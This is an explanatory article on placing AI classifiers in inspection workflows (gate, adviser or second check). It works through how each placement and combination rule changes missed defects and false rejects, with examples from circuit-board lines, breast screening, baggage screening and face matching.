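# Where to place an AI classifier in an inspection workflow, and what each placement does to missed defects and false rejects

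## Inspection errors and the three places for a classifier

Inspection means checking an item against a requirement and deciding whether to accept or reject it. *Inspection procedures in manufacturing processes* (Genta, Galetto and Franceschini, 2020) quotes an international standard that uses the term for measuring, examining, testing and gauging both products and services. Factories inspect welds and solder joints, airports inspect bags, and breast-screening programmes inspect X-ray images of women, nearly all of whom have no cancer. *Manual, Hybrid and Automated Inspection Literature and Current Research* (Kopardekar, Mital and Anand, 1993) still described partial automation as an occasional compromise for cases where full automation was too expensive or not technically possible.

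Today the automated part is often an AI classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to score how likely each item is to be defective. It flags an item if the score exceeds a set threshold. Within the workflow, the classifier can decide some cases alone, inform a human inspector's decision, or serve as one of two checks on the same item. The placement changes how many defective items get through and how many good ones are rejected, even when the classifier and the inspector stay the same.

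### Search, decision and two kinds of error

An inspector checking a circuit board has to search for anything that looks wrong and then decide whether each thing found is a defect. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* calls search and decision the most complex steps of an inspection, and Drury, a co-author, considers search the step least likely to go well. If the search fails, the inspector doesn't see the bad joint and misses the defect. If the decision is wrong, the inspector may accept a cracked joint or reject a harmless smear.

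Human inspectors make these errors often. See and colleagues give a minimum error rate of about one in a thousand for very simple accept-or-reject tasks, but an error rate of 20% to 30% for most inspection tasks, a range that goes back to work from 1975. Misses are much more frequent than false alarms. See and colleagues report a detection rate of only around 50% in liquid penetrant testing, which makes surface cracks visible.

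An *escape* is a defective item that passes inspection, and the escape rate is the share of defective items that pass. A *false reject* is a good item that fails inspection, and the false-reject rate is the share of good items that fail. Statisticians call escapes type II errors and false rejects type I errors. *Prevalence*, which manufacturers call the defect rate, is the share of items reaching an inspector that are defective. Some mathematical models of production assumed error-free inspection. According to Genta and colleagues, Hurst's 1973 model was the first to allow for both errors.

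An escape is usually the more serious mistake, since a faulty board can fail in a customer's equipment and a missed bomb can kill. False rejects cause scrap, rework and wasted labour. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) adds that too many false rejects also reduce operators' confidence, which matters when operators have to act on the classifier's alarms.

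One invented example will serve for all the arithmetic. A line produces 10,000 circuit boards, of which 100 are defective, so the prevalence is 1%. The classifier has an escape rate of 10% and a false-reject rate of 5%. The human inspector has an escape rate of 20% and a false-reject rate of 2%. Working alone, each would produce these results:

| | Escapes (of 100 defective boards) | False rejects (of 9,900 good boards) | All rejected boards | Share of rejected boards that are defective |
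|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 10 | 495 | 585 | 15% |
| Human alone | 20 | 198 | 278 | 29% |

The last column looks poor for both because defects are rare. Good boards outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1, so even a small false-reject rate produces more rejected good boards than there are defects to find. If the prevalence were halved and the classifier's two rates stayed the same, only about one in twelve rejected boards would be defective.

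The same imbalance makes overall accuracy misleading. The human judges 97.8% of the boards correctly and the classifier 95.0%, but passing every board without inspecting it would score 99%. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, criticise research on circuit-board inspection for relying on accuracy when the classes are imbalanced. In the data they used, the larger class made up 99% of the cases.

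### Sensitivity and criterion

The classifier in the table catches more defects than the human inspector but also rejects more good boards, so neither is clearly better. Signal detection theory, which statisticians and psychologists developed in the 1950s, can be used to compare them. It assumes that an inspector has some amount of evidence that each item is defective, and rejects the item when that evidence exceeds a cut-off. The evidence is stronger on average for defective items, but it varies from item to item, and the distributions for good and defective items overlap. For a classifier, the evidence is the score and the cut-off is the threshold. We cannot observe a person's evidence or cut-off directly, but we can estimate the cut-off from their error rates.

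Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the formulas. Let H be the share of defective items that the inspector rejects, which is one minus the escape rate, and let F be the false-reject rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.282. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

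The first measure, sensitivity or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations. An inspector who cannot tell good items from defective ones has a d′ of 0. (Medical papers use "sensitivity" for H, the share of cancers found.) The second measure, the criterion or c, is the distance of the cut-off from the neutral point midway between the two averages. A positive c means the inspector leans towards passing items.

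For the classifier in the example, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.05) is −1.645, which gives a d′ of 2.93 and a c of 0.18. For the human, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.02) is −2.054, which gives a d′ of 2.90 and a c of 0.61. The two are almost equally good at telling defective boards from good ones, but the human requires more evidence before rejecting a board.

Moving the classifier's threshold shows how close the classifier and the human are. If the threshold is raised until the classifier rejects only 2% of good boards, as the human does, the formulas predict about 19 escapes, compared with the human's 20. If it is lowered until only one defective board escapes, the classifier rejects 27% of the good boards, or about 2,700. With d′ fixed, reducing one error increases the other. Stanislaw and Todorov state that the hit rate can rise while false alarms fall only if the two distributions overlap less.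 A sharper image or a better-trained classifier might reduce the overlap, as might a second opinion that errs on different items.

Distinguishing sensitivity from criterion helps in choosing a remedy. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a drifting criterion. Remedies for declining sensitivity would then not fix the problem.

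The formulas assume that both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal standard deviations particularly doubtful, and this assumption cannot be tested with accept-or-reject data alone. If the standard deviations differ, d′ shifts with the criterion, and predictions like the 19 escapes above are only approximate. A classifier's owner can avoid relying on the assumption by trying every threshold on a set of labelled items and plotting the resulting pairs of rates. An inspector who only accepts or rejects supplies one such pair, so an experimenter who wants more has to ask for graded confidence ratings.

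Radiology provides an early example of using the criterion in practice. In 1949 a president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, and differing criteria turned out to be part of the cause. Radiologists were then told to read all the images with a liberal criterion and re-examine the positive ones with a conservative one. A modern circuit-board line works in much the same way, except that a machine makes the first pass.

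### Three placements on a circuit-board line

On the lines that Pfab and Rothering describe, an automated optical inspection system photographs each board after soldering and checks measurements of the solder joints against limits that a test engineer has set. Boards within the limits move on to the next process. An operator at a manual station examines the others and finds that many are good. Suppose the plant has a trained classifier and one operator, and a single board is coming down the line.

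If the classifier is a *gate*, its verdict is final for some boards, and the effect on errors depends on which ones. Under automatic rejection, flagged boards go straight to scrap or rework, and the operator inspects only the rest. A defective board escapes only if both the classifier and the operator miss it, so fewer escape than with either alone. But every false alarm from the classifier becomes a false reject that nobody reviews, and the operator adds further false rejects.

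In automatic clearance, by contrast, the operator inspects only the boards that the classifier flags, and the rest move on without a human look. A good board is scrapped only if the classifier flags it and the operator then rejects it, so false rejects fall. But every defect the classifier misses escapes, as does any defect the operator misses among the flagged boards. Readers can therefore tell very little about what an inspection will let through from the word "gate" alone.

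The optical system in front of the manual station already acts as a gate, automatically clearing the boards it does not flag. To relieve the operator, several research groups have proposed a second gate, a learned classifier that clears some of the flagged boards before they reach the station. Pfab and Rothering set two targets that they regard as realistic for a factory floor. Of the boards flagged by the optical system, the classifier should clear at least 40% of the good ones and at most 1% of the defective ones. They call wrongly clearing a defective board a slip. The 1% excludes defective boards that the optical system had already passed and those that the operator will miss later, so it is not the line's escape rate. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* warns that an over-aggressive filter of this type may suppress genuine defects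 along with false alarms.

If the classifier is an *adviser*, it takes over part of the search, but the operator still sees every board, along with the classifier's marks, alarm or score, and makes the decision. The outcome depends on the error rates of both the classifier and the operator, and on how often the operator follows an alarm or trusts the absence of one. See and colleagues expect human weaknesses in decision-making to become more prominent once a machine helps with the search.

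If the classifier is a *second check*, it and the operator both inspect the same board, preferably without access to each other's results, and a fixed rule combines the two results. The rule may be to reject the board if either rejects it, to reject it only if both do, or to send disagreements to another person to decide. Unlike a gate, a second check does not reduce the number of boards the operator inspects, though it can save labour if it replaces one of two human inspectors.

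Breast screening uses other names for all of these. A reject is a woman recalled for further examination, a false reject is a needless recall, and an escape is a missed cancer. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) sort the uses of AI into triage, concurrent overlay and independent second reader, which correspond closely to gate, adviser and second check. Some triage schemes contain both kinds of gate. In a Danish simulation they review, the system cleared mammograms with low scores, recalled women with very high scores, and left the rest to two radiologists. In airport baggage screening, a reject is an alarm on a bag, and See and colleagues describe an adviser arrangement in which automation helps with the search and the officer makes the final decision.

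Medical researchers addressed the placement question before it arose for AI. Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006), in *Comparative accuracy*, argued that researchers should judge a new diagnostic test by its role in the existing pathway, as a replacement, as triage or as an add-on, rather than by its accuracy alone. In machine learning, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, distinguish assistance, combination and delegation. Delegation differs slightly from the gate on a circuit-board line, because the ideal delegation rule sends each case to the human or the classifier, depending on which is more likely to judge it correctly. This requires an estimate of both the human's ability and the classifier's.

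The broader label "human-AI team" obscures such differences. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 papers into five clusters with distinct structures and doubted that findings from one cluster apply to another. An experiment with a classifier used as an adviser may therefore not tell us much about one used as a gate.

### Finding out what escaped

False rejects are found during follow-up, when a technician tests a rejected board and finds that it works, or when further examinations show that a recalled woman is healthy. Escapes have already passed inspection, so to count them investigators must either wait for the defects to become apparent or plant defects in known locations.

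Cancer researchers identify missed cancers by waiting for later diagnoses. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* counts interval cancers as false negatives, including any breast cancer diagnosed within 24 months of a negative screen. This count is only a proxy for true escapes. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* cites a re-reading of earlier mammograms in which about 35% of interval cancers had been visible but overlooked. The rest were not visible on the last mammogram, so no inspector could have caught them.

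The definition of a miss can change the figures considerably. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Sweden that compared AI-supported screening with standard reading by two radiologists. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), standard reading found 73.8% of cancers and AI-supported screening found 80.5%, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. In inspection terms, the escape rates were 26.2% and 19.5%, and the false-reject rate was 1.5% for both, close to the rates for the human inspector in the running example.

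In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study of 115,973 mammograms, the first reader found only 43.7% of cancers and the AI system found 54.1%. The first reader's rate is lower than the rate for paired readers partly because it measures one person working alone. But the study also followed women for 39 months, and a longer follow-up includes more cancers that were invisible or absent on the day of the screen. Escape rates from studies with different follow-up periods are therefore not comparable.

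Low prevalence also means a long wait for enough cases. Sossavi and colleagues give 0.5% as the typical prevalence in European programmes, so 10,000 screens contain about 50 cancers. They put the resulting uncertainty in the cancer-detection rate at 0.14 percentage points either way, more than a quarter of the prevalence.

Seeded tests avoid the wait. Ann Speed's team has run them for the US Transportation Security Administration, showing officers X-ray images of mock passenger bags, some containing threats, on software that imitates the checkpoint display. More than 1,000 officers at 10 airports have taken part. See and colleagues report that differences between officers were often much larger than the effects of whatever the experimenters varied.

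Realistic flaws are expensive to produce for industrial studies. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, therefore simulated X-ray images of a weld with 105 cracks, between zero and three per image, and had five inspectors examine the set twice. Detection varied appreciably between inspectors, but the variation between cracks was much larger. A tilt of a few degrees can make an easily visible tight crack lose all contrast, and then even the most attentive inspector will miss it.

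An escape rate is an average over a particular mix of flaws. Engineers often instead plot the probability of detection against flaw size and read off the size at which it reaches 90%. A seeded test underestimates the escape rate if its flaws are larger than the real ones or placed where they are easier to find. Planting many flaws also raises the defect rate, which See and colleagues list among the factors that affect how well people inspect.

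## How two inspectors' errors combine

When a classifier and a human inspector both judge a circuit board, they usually agree. If both pass the board, it moves on, and if both reject it, it goes to scrap or rework. A plant needs a rule only for the boards on which they disagree. Under the *either-rejects rule*, one rejection is enough to reject the board. Under the *both-must-reject rule*, the board passes unless both reject it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), which discusses medical diagnosis, calls the either-rejects rule "diagnostic alertness" and the both-must-reject rule "diagnostic skepticism".

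### The rules when errors are independent

The classifier has escape rate e₁ and false-reject rate f₁, and the human has e₂ and f₂. We assume for now that their errors are independent. This means the human is equally likely to miss a defective board whether the classifier caught it or missed it, and equally likely to reject a good board whether the classifier passed it or rejected it.

The calculation has to treat defective and good boards separately. In the example from the previous section, the classifier rejects 5.85% of all boards, the human rejects 2.78%, and both reject the same 82 boards in 10,000. Multiplying the two rates would give only 16, which is too low because both inspectors respond to real defects.

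Under the either-rejects rule, a defective board escapes only if both inspectors miss it. A good board passes only if both pass it, which happens with probability (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂). So:

escape rate = e₁e₂

false-reject rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

Under the both-must-reject rule, the line catches a defective board only if both inspectors reject it, and it rejects a good board only if both wrongly reject it:

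escape rate = 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)

false-reject rate = f₁f₂

For the 100 defective and 9,900 good boards in the example, the either-rejects rule gives an escape rate of 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2 boards, and a false-reject rate of 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.069, or about 683 boards. The both-must-reject rule gives an escape rate of 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.28, or 28 boards, and a false-reject rate of 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or about 10 boards. Of the rejected boards, 13% are defective under the either-rejects rule and 88% under the both-must-reject rule.

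Each rule makes fewer errors of one kind than either inspector alone, and more of the other. Moving a single classifier's threshold also trades one error for the other, but adding a human gives a much better trade if the two inspectors' errors are independent. By the signal detection formulas in the previous section, a classifier working alone could get down to 2 escapes only by rejecting about 1,900 good boards, nearly three times as many as the either-rejects rule does. To get down to 10 false rejects, it would have to let about 56 defective boards escape, twice as many as the both-must-reject rule does.

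The both-must-reject rule makes fewer mistakes in total here, 38 against 685, mostly because few of the boards are defective. Campagner and colleagues likewise expect this rule to do well when prevalence is low and the either-rejects rule to do well when it is high. With these error rates, the two rules would make the same number of mistakes if about 21% of the boards were defective. These totals treat a missed bomb and a needless bag search as equally bad, so choosing between the rules also requires judging how bad each kind of error is.

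The formulas extend to more inspectors. *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025) considers several people who judge the same units without seeing each other's verdicts, a practice it reports in aerospace, defence and luxury goods. Its "unanimity" criterion accepts a unit only if every inspector accepts it, so it is the same as the either-rejects rule. If the example line added a second, equally good human under this rule, escapes would fall from 2 to 0.4 on average, but false rejects would rise from 683 to about 867. The paper studies plans that accept or reject an entire lot based on a sample. It finds that unanimity makes these plans too strict unless the inspectors' errors are very rare, while a majority vote still works even with moderate to high error rates.

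### Arbitration by a third inspector

In *arbitration*, the plant calls in a third inspector only when the classifier and the human disagree about a board. This gives the same result as a majority vote among all three, because a third vote cannot change the result when the first two agree.

In the example, the classifier and the human disagree on 26 defective boards, of which the human misses 18 and the classifier misses 8. They also disagree on about 673 good boards, for a total of about 699 disputes. Suppose the arbitrator is as good as the human and makes independent errors. The arbitrator wrongly passes 20% of the 26 defective boards, or about 5. Adding the 2 that both earlier inspectors missed gives 7 escapes. The arbitrator also wrongly rejects 2% of the disputed good boards, or about 13. Adding the 10 that both earlier inspectors rejected gives 23 false rejects.

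With e₃ as the arbitrator's escape rate, the general formula is:

escape rate = e₁e₂ + e₃[e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)]

The false-reject rate has the same form, with f in place of e. Unlike the two simple rules, arbitration here makes fewer errors of each kind than either the classifier or the human alone. It needs 699 extra inspections, about 96% of them on good boards. Its advantage depends heavily on the arbitrator judging disputed boards as accurately as ordinary ones, which real arbitrators may not do.

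### Which placement follows which rule

When a plant uses the classifier as a gate, the order of work determines the combination rule, even if the plant never writes one down. Automatic rejection follows the either-rejects rule, because a board passes only if both the classifier and the human pass it. If the classifier instead clears boards automatically, the both-must-reject rule applies, because the line rejects a board only if the classifier flags it and the human agrees.

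A blinded second check can follow either rule, or use arbitration, depending on how the plant handles disagreements. The formulas do not apply when the classifier acts as an adviser, because its marks may have influenced the human's verdict.

Placements that follow the same rule have the same error rates in theory but need very different amounts of labour. Under automatic clearance, the human inspects only the 585 boards that the classifier flags, while under automatic rejection, the human inspects the other 9,415.

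| Arrangement | Escapes (of 100 defective boards) | False rejects (of 9,900 good boards) | Human inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 10 | 495 | 0 |
| Human alone | 20 | 198 | 10,000 |
| Automatic rejection, human inspects the rest (either-rejects) | 2 | 683 | 9,415 |
| Second check, either-rejects | 2 | 683 | 10,000 |
| Automatic clearance, human reviews flagged boards (both-must-reject) | 28 | 10 | 585 |
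| Second check, both-must-reject | 28 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Second check with arbitration | 7 | 23 | 10,699 |

Under the both-must-reject rule, having the human inspect the 9,415 unflagged boards cannot change whether any of them is rejected. The extra inspection does reveal defects that the classifier missed and the human caught, 8 in this example. A plant with an automatic-clearance gate would not learn of these defects until they caused failures later. The extra inspection also makes arbitration possible.

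### Errors that fall on the same boards

Two inspectors may well tend to miss the same defects. The general formula for the share of defective boards that both miss adds a covariance term:

P(both miss) = e₁e₂ + covariance

The covariance is zero if the misses are independent, positive if they tend to fall on the same boards, and negative if they tend to fall on different ones. If it is 0.02 in the example, the share that both miss rises from 0.02 to 0.04, so escapes under the either-rejects rule double from 2 to 4. Under the both-must-reject rule, escapes fall from 28 to 26.

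The two rules respond in opposite ways to overlapping errors because the total number of misses is fixed. The classifier makes 10 misses and the human makes 20, for a total of 30. With independent errors, 2 boards are missed by both and 26 by only one. With a covariance of 0.02, 4 boards are missed by both and 22 by only one. The either-rejects rule lets through only the boards that both miss, so its escapes rise from 2 to 4. The both-must-reject rule lets through every board that at least one of them misses, so its escapes fall from 28 to 26. The escapes under the two rules always add up to 30.

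If all 10 of the classifier's misses were among the human's 20, the either-rejects rule would let 10 defective boards escape, as many as the classifier alone, and the human would add only false rejects. If none of the misses overlapped, no defective board would escape under the either-rejects rule, and 30 would escape under the both-must-reject rule.

A covariance of 0.02 is easier to interpret as a correlation. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, write the covariance as the correlation multiplied by √[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)]. That square root is 0.12 in the example, so the correlation between the two inspectors' misses is only about 0.17. Many researchers would call that correlation weak, but it is enough to double the escapes.

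False rejects follow the same pattern. The classifier and the human make 693 false rejections between them, and if their errors are independent, they coincide on about 10 boards. If both tend to mistake the same harmless smears for cracks, they might coincide on 50 boards, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13. False rejects would then rise from 10 to 50 under the both-must-reject rule, but fall only from 683 to 643 under the either-rejects rule. Shared weaknesses therefore most increase the error that each rule is meant to reduce, which is escapes under the either-rejects rule and false rejects under the both-must-reject rule.

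Guo and colleagues also derive a critical correlation, above which no rule based on the two verdicts and their confidence scores can be more accurate than the better inspector alone. Their simple formula for this threshold is an approximation for inspectors who do little better than guessing, so it does not give a usable limit for a line like this one. The threshold also applies to overall accuracy, which is a poor measure of escapes when defects are rare.

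Medical studies provide data on how often human and AI errors actually overlap. Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven sets of clinical judgements in which clinicians gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI system's. In one set, which used a real AI tool, 21 endoscopists assessed 504 video clips of bowel growths. From the published counts, the endoscopists were wrong in 23% of judgements and the tool in 27%. Independent errors would have coincided in about 6% of judgements, but both were wrong in 13%. The other set with a real AI system, on spinal fractures, shows almost no excess overlap (4.9% against an expected 4.7%), though it used only 12 X-ray images. The remaining five sets used simulated AI systems, so their overlap is weaker evidence of how real classifiers err. All these figures mix misses with false alarms, so a plant could not use them to estimate the covariance for its escapes,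 but they suggest that independence is an optimistic assumption.

### Items that are hard for both inspectors

Two inspectors may not err independently even if neither sees the other's verdict. Campagner and colleagues describe independence as an idealised version of that situation. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, explain why keeping the inspectors apart does not guarantee independence. They studied a reader of mammograms who uses a tool that marks suspicious features, and they applied methods engineers use to analyse backup systems that may fail together.

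Their explanation starts from the fact that some cancers are harder to see than others. For any one mammogram, the tool has some probability of missing the cancer and so does the reader. If they work separately, multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that both miss that particular cancer. But the probabilities vary from one mammogram to the next. If the mammograms that are hard for the tool are usually hard for the reader as well, their misses will coincide more often across the whole set than their average rates suggest. In symbols, let m(x) be the machine's probability of missing item x and h(x) the human's. Then:

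covariance = average over all defective items of [m(x) − e₁][h(x) − e₂]

The term is positive when the machine and the human do worse than their own averages on the same items.

A mix of easy and hard defects is enough to produce the covariance of 0.02 on the circuit-board line. Suppose 80 of the 100 defects are easy and 20 are hard. The classifier misses 5% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, which averages to 10%. The human misses 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, which averages to 20%. Within each group the errors are independent, so both miss 80 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.4 easy defects and 20 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 3.6 hard ones, and the hard defects account for 90% of the escapes. The total under the either-rejects rule is 4 escapes, twice the 2 expected from the average rates, although neither inspector has influenced the other.

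Strigini and colleagues conclude that a tool especially good at finding the cancers that readers find most difficult could be very useful, even if it were much worse on most others. Suppose the plant could buy another classifier that misses 20% of the easy defects but only 2% of the hard ones. Its overall escape rate is 16.4%, compared with the original's 10%, yet only about 1.8 defects get past both it and the human, compared with 4 for the original. A buyer who compared only the classifiers' own escape rates would therefore choose the wrong one for an either-rejects line. For a both-must-reject line, the original is still better, with 26 escapes against about 35.

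Strigini and colleagues also worked through an example in which the reader sees the tool's marks. They invented the figures but describe the orders of magnitude as realistic. In the example, 90% of the cancers seen in ordinary use are easy and 10% are difficult.

| | Tool fails to mark the cancer | Reader's miss rate when the tool marks it | Reader's miss rate when the tool fails |
|---|---|---|---|
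| Easy cancers | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult cancers | 41% | 40% | 90% |

The reader misses 18.9% of cancers overall. Cutting the tool's failures tenfold on only the difficult cancers would lower that to 17.1%. The same cut on only the easy cancers, which are nine times as common, would lower it just to 18.7%, because the reader finds most of them with or without a mark. Even with a tool that never failed, the reader would still miss 16.6% unless the reader's own skills improved.

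A trial can give a misleading error rate if its mix of cases differs from that in ordinary use. In this example, if 20% of the cancers in a trial were difficult, the reader would miss 23.5% of all the cancers in it, compared with 18.9% in ordinary use, even though the reader and the tool were the same. Strigini and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the error rates for each group of cases and weighting them by how common that group is in practice. This correction works only if the cases within each group are reasonably similar and people behave in practice as they did in the trial.

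The reader misses 40% of the difficult cancers that the tool marks and 90% of those it does not. Strigini and colleagues warn that the missing mark might not have caused this difference. The "difficult" group may contain easier cancers, which both the reader and the tool usually find, and harder ones, which both usually miss. This would produce a gap even if the reader ignored every mark. The marks may also influence the reader. In later work on a similar tool, *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) report that it reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on others. Shared difficulty and influence can leave similar patterns in the data, but they need different remedies, because hiding the classifier's output from the human removes only the influence.

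### Stricter thresholds and human review in face matching

A face-recognition algorithm compares two photographs, scores their similarity, and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. At a checkpoint, the item to reject is an impostor. A false match lets the impostor through, so it is an escape, although biometrics researchers call it a false positive. If a human reviews every match and can overturn it, the workflow follows the either-rejects rule, because an impostor gets through only when both the algorithm and the human accept the pair.

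Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how well people catch the false matches that commercial algorithms make. They used passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people to set thresholds for four algorithms of comparable accuracy, then picked pairs of different people whose scores fell into three security intervals. Pairs in the lower interval would pass at a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000 comparisons, but not at one that allows one in 10,000. The medium interval ran from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and the higher interval from one in 100,000 to one in a million.

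The reviewers were 801 volunteers without training in face comparison. Each saw 12 pairs chosen with one of the algorithms, three from each interval and three that showed the same person. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. They did not know what the algorithm had decided, so any connection between its errors and theirs had to come from the faces.

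The reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the lower interval and 21% of those from the higher one. Their sensitivity, d′, fell from 1.81 to 1.24. Raising the threshold removes the pairs that look least alike to the algorithm, and the remaining pairs are also harder for people to tell apart. In Strigini and colleagues' terms, a pair's difficulty for the machine and its difficulty for the human rise together.

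A stricter threshold is still well worth using if the aim is to stop impostors. Suppose the algorithm makes a million comparisons between an impostor and the person whose identity the impostor claims. At a threshold of one in 1,000, it accepts 1,000, and at the rates in the study the reviewers would let through roughly 90. At one in 100,000, it accepts 10, and the reviewers would let through about 2. If they did as well at the stricter setting as on the easiest pairs, they would let through fewer than 1. A designer who multiplied the stricter false-match rate by a human miss rate measured on easier pairs would therefore underestimate the number of impostors who get through by more than half. The estimates of 90 and 2 probably overstate the reviewers' misses somewhat, because the experimenters chose the highest-scoring pairs in each interval.

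The either-rejects rule also added false rejects. If "not sure" counts as a rejection, the reviewers rejected a third of the pairs that showed the same person. The experimenters had picked same-person pairs with unusually low scores, so the rate for ordinary travellers should be lower. The mix of nine different-person pairs to three same-person pairs may also have encouraged reviewers to answer "different".

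Some algorithms' errors were harder for reviewers to catch than others', even though the algorithms had similar error rates. The published sensitivities and criteria imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of the higher-interval false matches for two of the algorithms, 24% for the third and 29% for the fourth. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that buyers should consider how well people catch an algorithm's errors, as well as how many it makes. Their conclusion fits the difficulty model, but the ranking of these four algorithms is less certain. Each figure depends on only three pairs of faces, so one pair of near-doubles could account for much of the difference between two algorithms. With hundreds of reviewers, the estimates for those pairs are precise, but other pairs might give a different order. The photographs were also high quality, and poorer ones might change the results for both the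 algorithms and the reviewers.

### Setting both criteria together

The comparison of 2 escapes with 28 assumes that the classifier and the human keep the same criteria under both rules, but a plant that changes the rule should also change the criteria. Under the either-rejects rule, the classifier's verdict matters only for boards that the human passes. Only 0.2% of those are defective, so the classifier should require strong evidence to reject one. Under the both-must-reject rule, its verdict matters only for boards that the human rejects. Of those, 29% are defective, so it should need much less evidence to reject one. The same reasoning applies to the human, and each one's best criterion depends on the other's.

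Drury and colleagues studied this problem for two human inspectors in *The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986). They modelled each inspector as a conservative signal detector and used an optimisation program to choose each one's payoff matrix (the rewards and penalties for right and wrong decisions). They then compared different ways of combining the two inspectors. Two inspectors were better than one, but the way of combining them changed system performance by only 5% to 10%. The choice of strategy was also robust to changes in the quality of incoming products, provided that the payoffs were optimal for each inspector.

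The example line shows how the choice of rule can matter much less than adding a second inspector. Suppose the plant wants to reject 2% of good boards overall, the same share as the human alone, and gives the classifier and the human equal false-reject rates. Under the either-rejects rule, each must reject only about 1% of good boards. The signal detection formulas then predict that each misses about 28% of the defective boards, and if their errors are independent, 7.8 defective boards escape. Under the both-must-reject rule, each can reject 14% of good boards and misses only about 3% of the defective ones, so 6.5 escape. With the human alone, 20 would escape.

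The choice of rule still has a large effect on labour. With these criteria, a human who reviews only flagged boards inspects about 1,500 of them, while one working after an automatic-rejection gate inspects about 9,800. In theory, reviewing only flagged boards could therefore give a plant slightly fewer escapes with less than a sixth of the human inspections.

The weak point in the calculation is that the human must also change their criterion and reject seven times as many good boards as before. That is harder than changing a classifier's threshold, which an engineer can do by typing in a number. If the plant lowers only the classifier's threshold, the both-must-reject rule still lets about 23 defective boards escape, because the human still misses 20% of defective boards. Drury and colleagues use payoffs to set the criterion in their model, and a real plant would need incentives or instructions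 that had the same effect.

Equal criteria are a reasonable starting point when the two inspectors are similar. In *Some properties of optimal thresholds in decentralized detection*, Irving and Tsitsiklis (1992) proved that two sensors with independent, normally distributed observations can use the same decision rule with no loss of performance. A classifier and a human often differ in skill, and their errors are often correlated, so a plant should check how well equal criteria work on labelled boards.

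*Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks* (Sylla, 1993) applies the signal detection approach to a human paired with a machine-vision system. Sylla and Drury's group both describe a limit on re-inspection that they call the fault rate effect, in which inspectors detect a smaller share of the defects at each successive stage. In the example, 1 board in 100 is defective at the start, but after automatic rejection only 10 defective boards remain among 9,415, or about 1 in 940. An inspector who missed 20% of the defects before may now miss more. If the miss rate rose to 40%, escapes would double from 2 to 4, as they did with a covariance of 0.02. For a human who reviews only flagged boards, defects are more common than at the start, at about 1 board in 6 or 7. The human's error rates for either gate should therefore come from a test with the mix of boards that the gate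 will deliver.

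## The classifier as a gate

A gate makes some of the classifier's errors final and leaves others for a person to correct. It also changes the mix of items the person sees, which can change how many defects the person misses.

### Three kinds of gate

Under automatic rejection, a person can correct the classifier's misses but not its false alarms. On the example line, the operator catches 8 of the 10 defective boards that the classifier missed, but cannot recover the 495 good boards that it flagged.

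Automatic clearance reverses this. The operator passes all but about 10 of those 495 good boards, but never sees the 10 defective boards that the classifier missed, so those escape. The operator also wrongly passes 18 of the 90 defective boards that the classifier flagged. Better review could prevent these 18 of the 28 escapes, but preventing the other 10 would require a better classifier or a lower threshold.

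How final an automatic rejection is depends on what happens next. A rejected board that is scrapped is lost, but a technician who tests boards before reworking them can return a good one to the line. At an airport, rejecting a bag usually means only that an officer searches it, so a false reject causes a delay of a few minutes.

A two-threshold gate combines both kinds. The classifier clears boards that score below a low threshold, rejects those that score above a high one, and leaves the middle band to the operator. Suppose the plant sets the low threshold so that 1% of defective boards fall below it, and the high one so that 0.1% of good boards exceed it. The signal detection formulas then predict roughly these numbers:

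| Score | Defective boards | Good boards | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low threshold | 1 | 7,185 | Classifier clears |
| Middle band | 56 | 2,705 | Operator |
| Above the high threshold | 43 | 10 | Classifier rejects |

If the operator's error rates stay the same, about 12 defective boards escape and the line rejects about 64 good ones. The operator working alone would let 20 defective boards escape, reject 198 good ones, and inspect 10,000 boards instead of about 2,760.

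Much of the benefit comes from the high threshold. Without it, the operator would also review the 53 highest-scoring boards and wrongly pass about 9 of the 43 defective ones. Automatically rejecting all 53 prevents those 9 escapes, but about 10 of the rejected boards are good.

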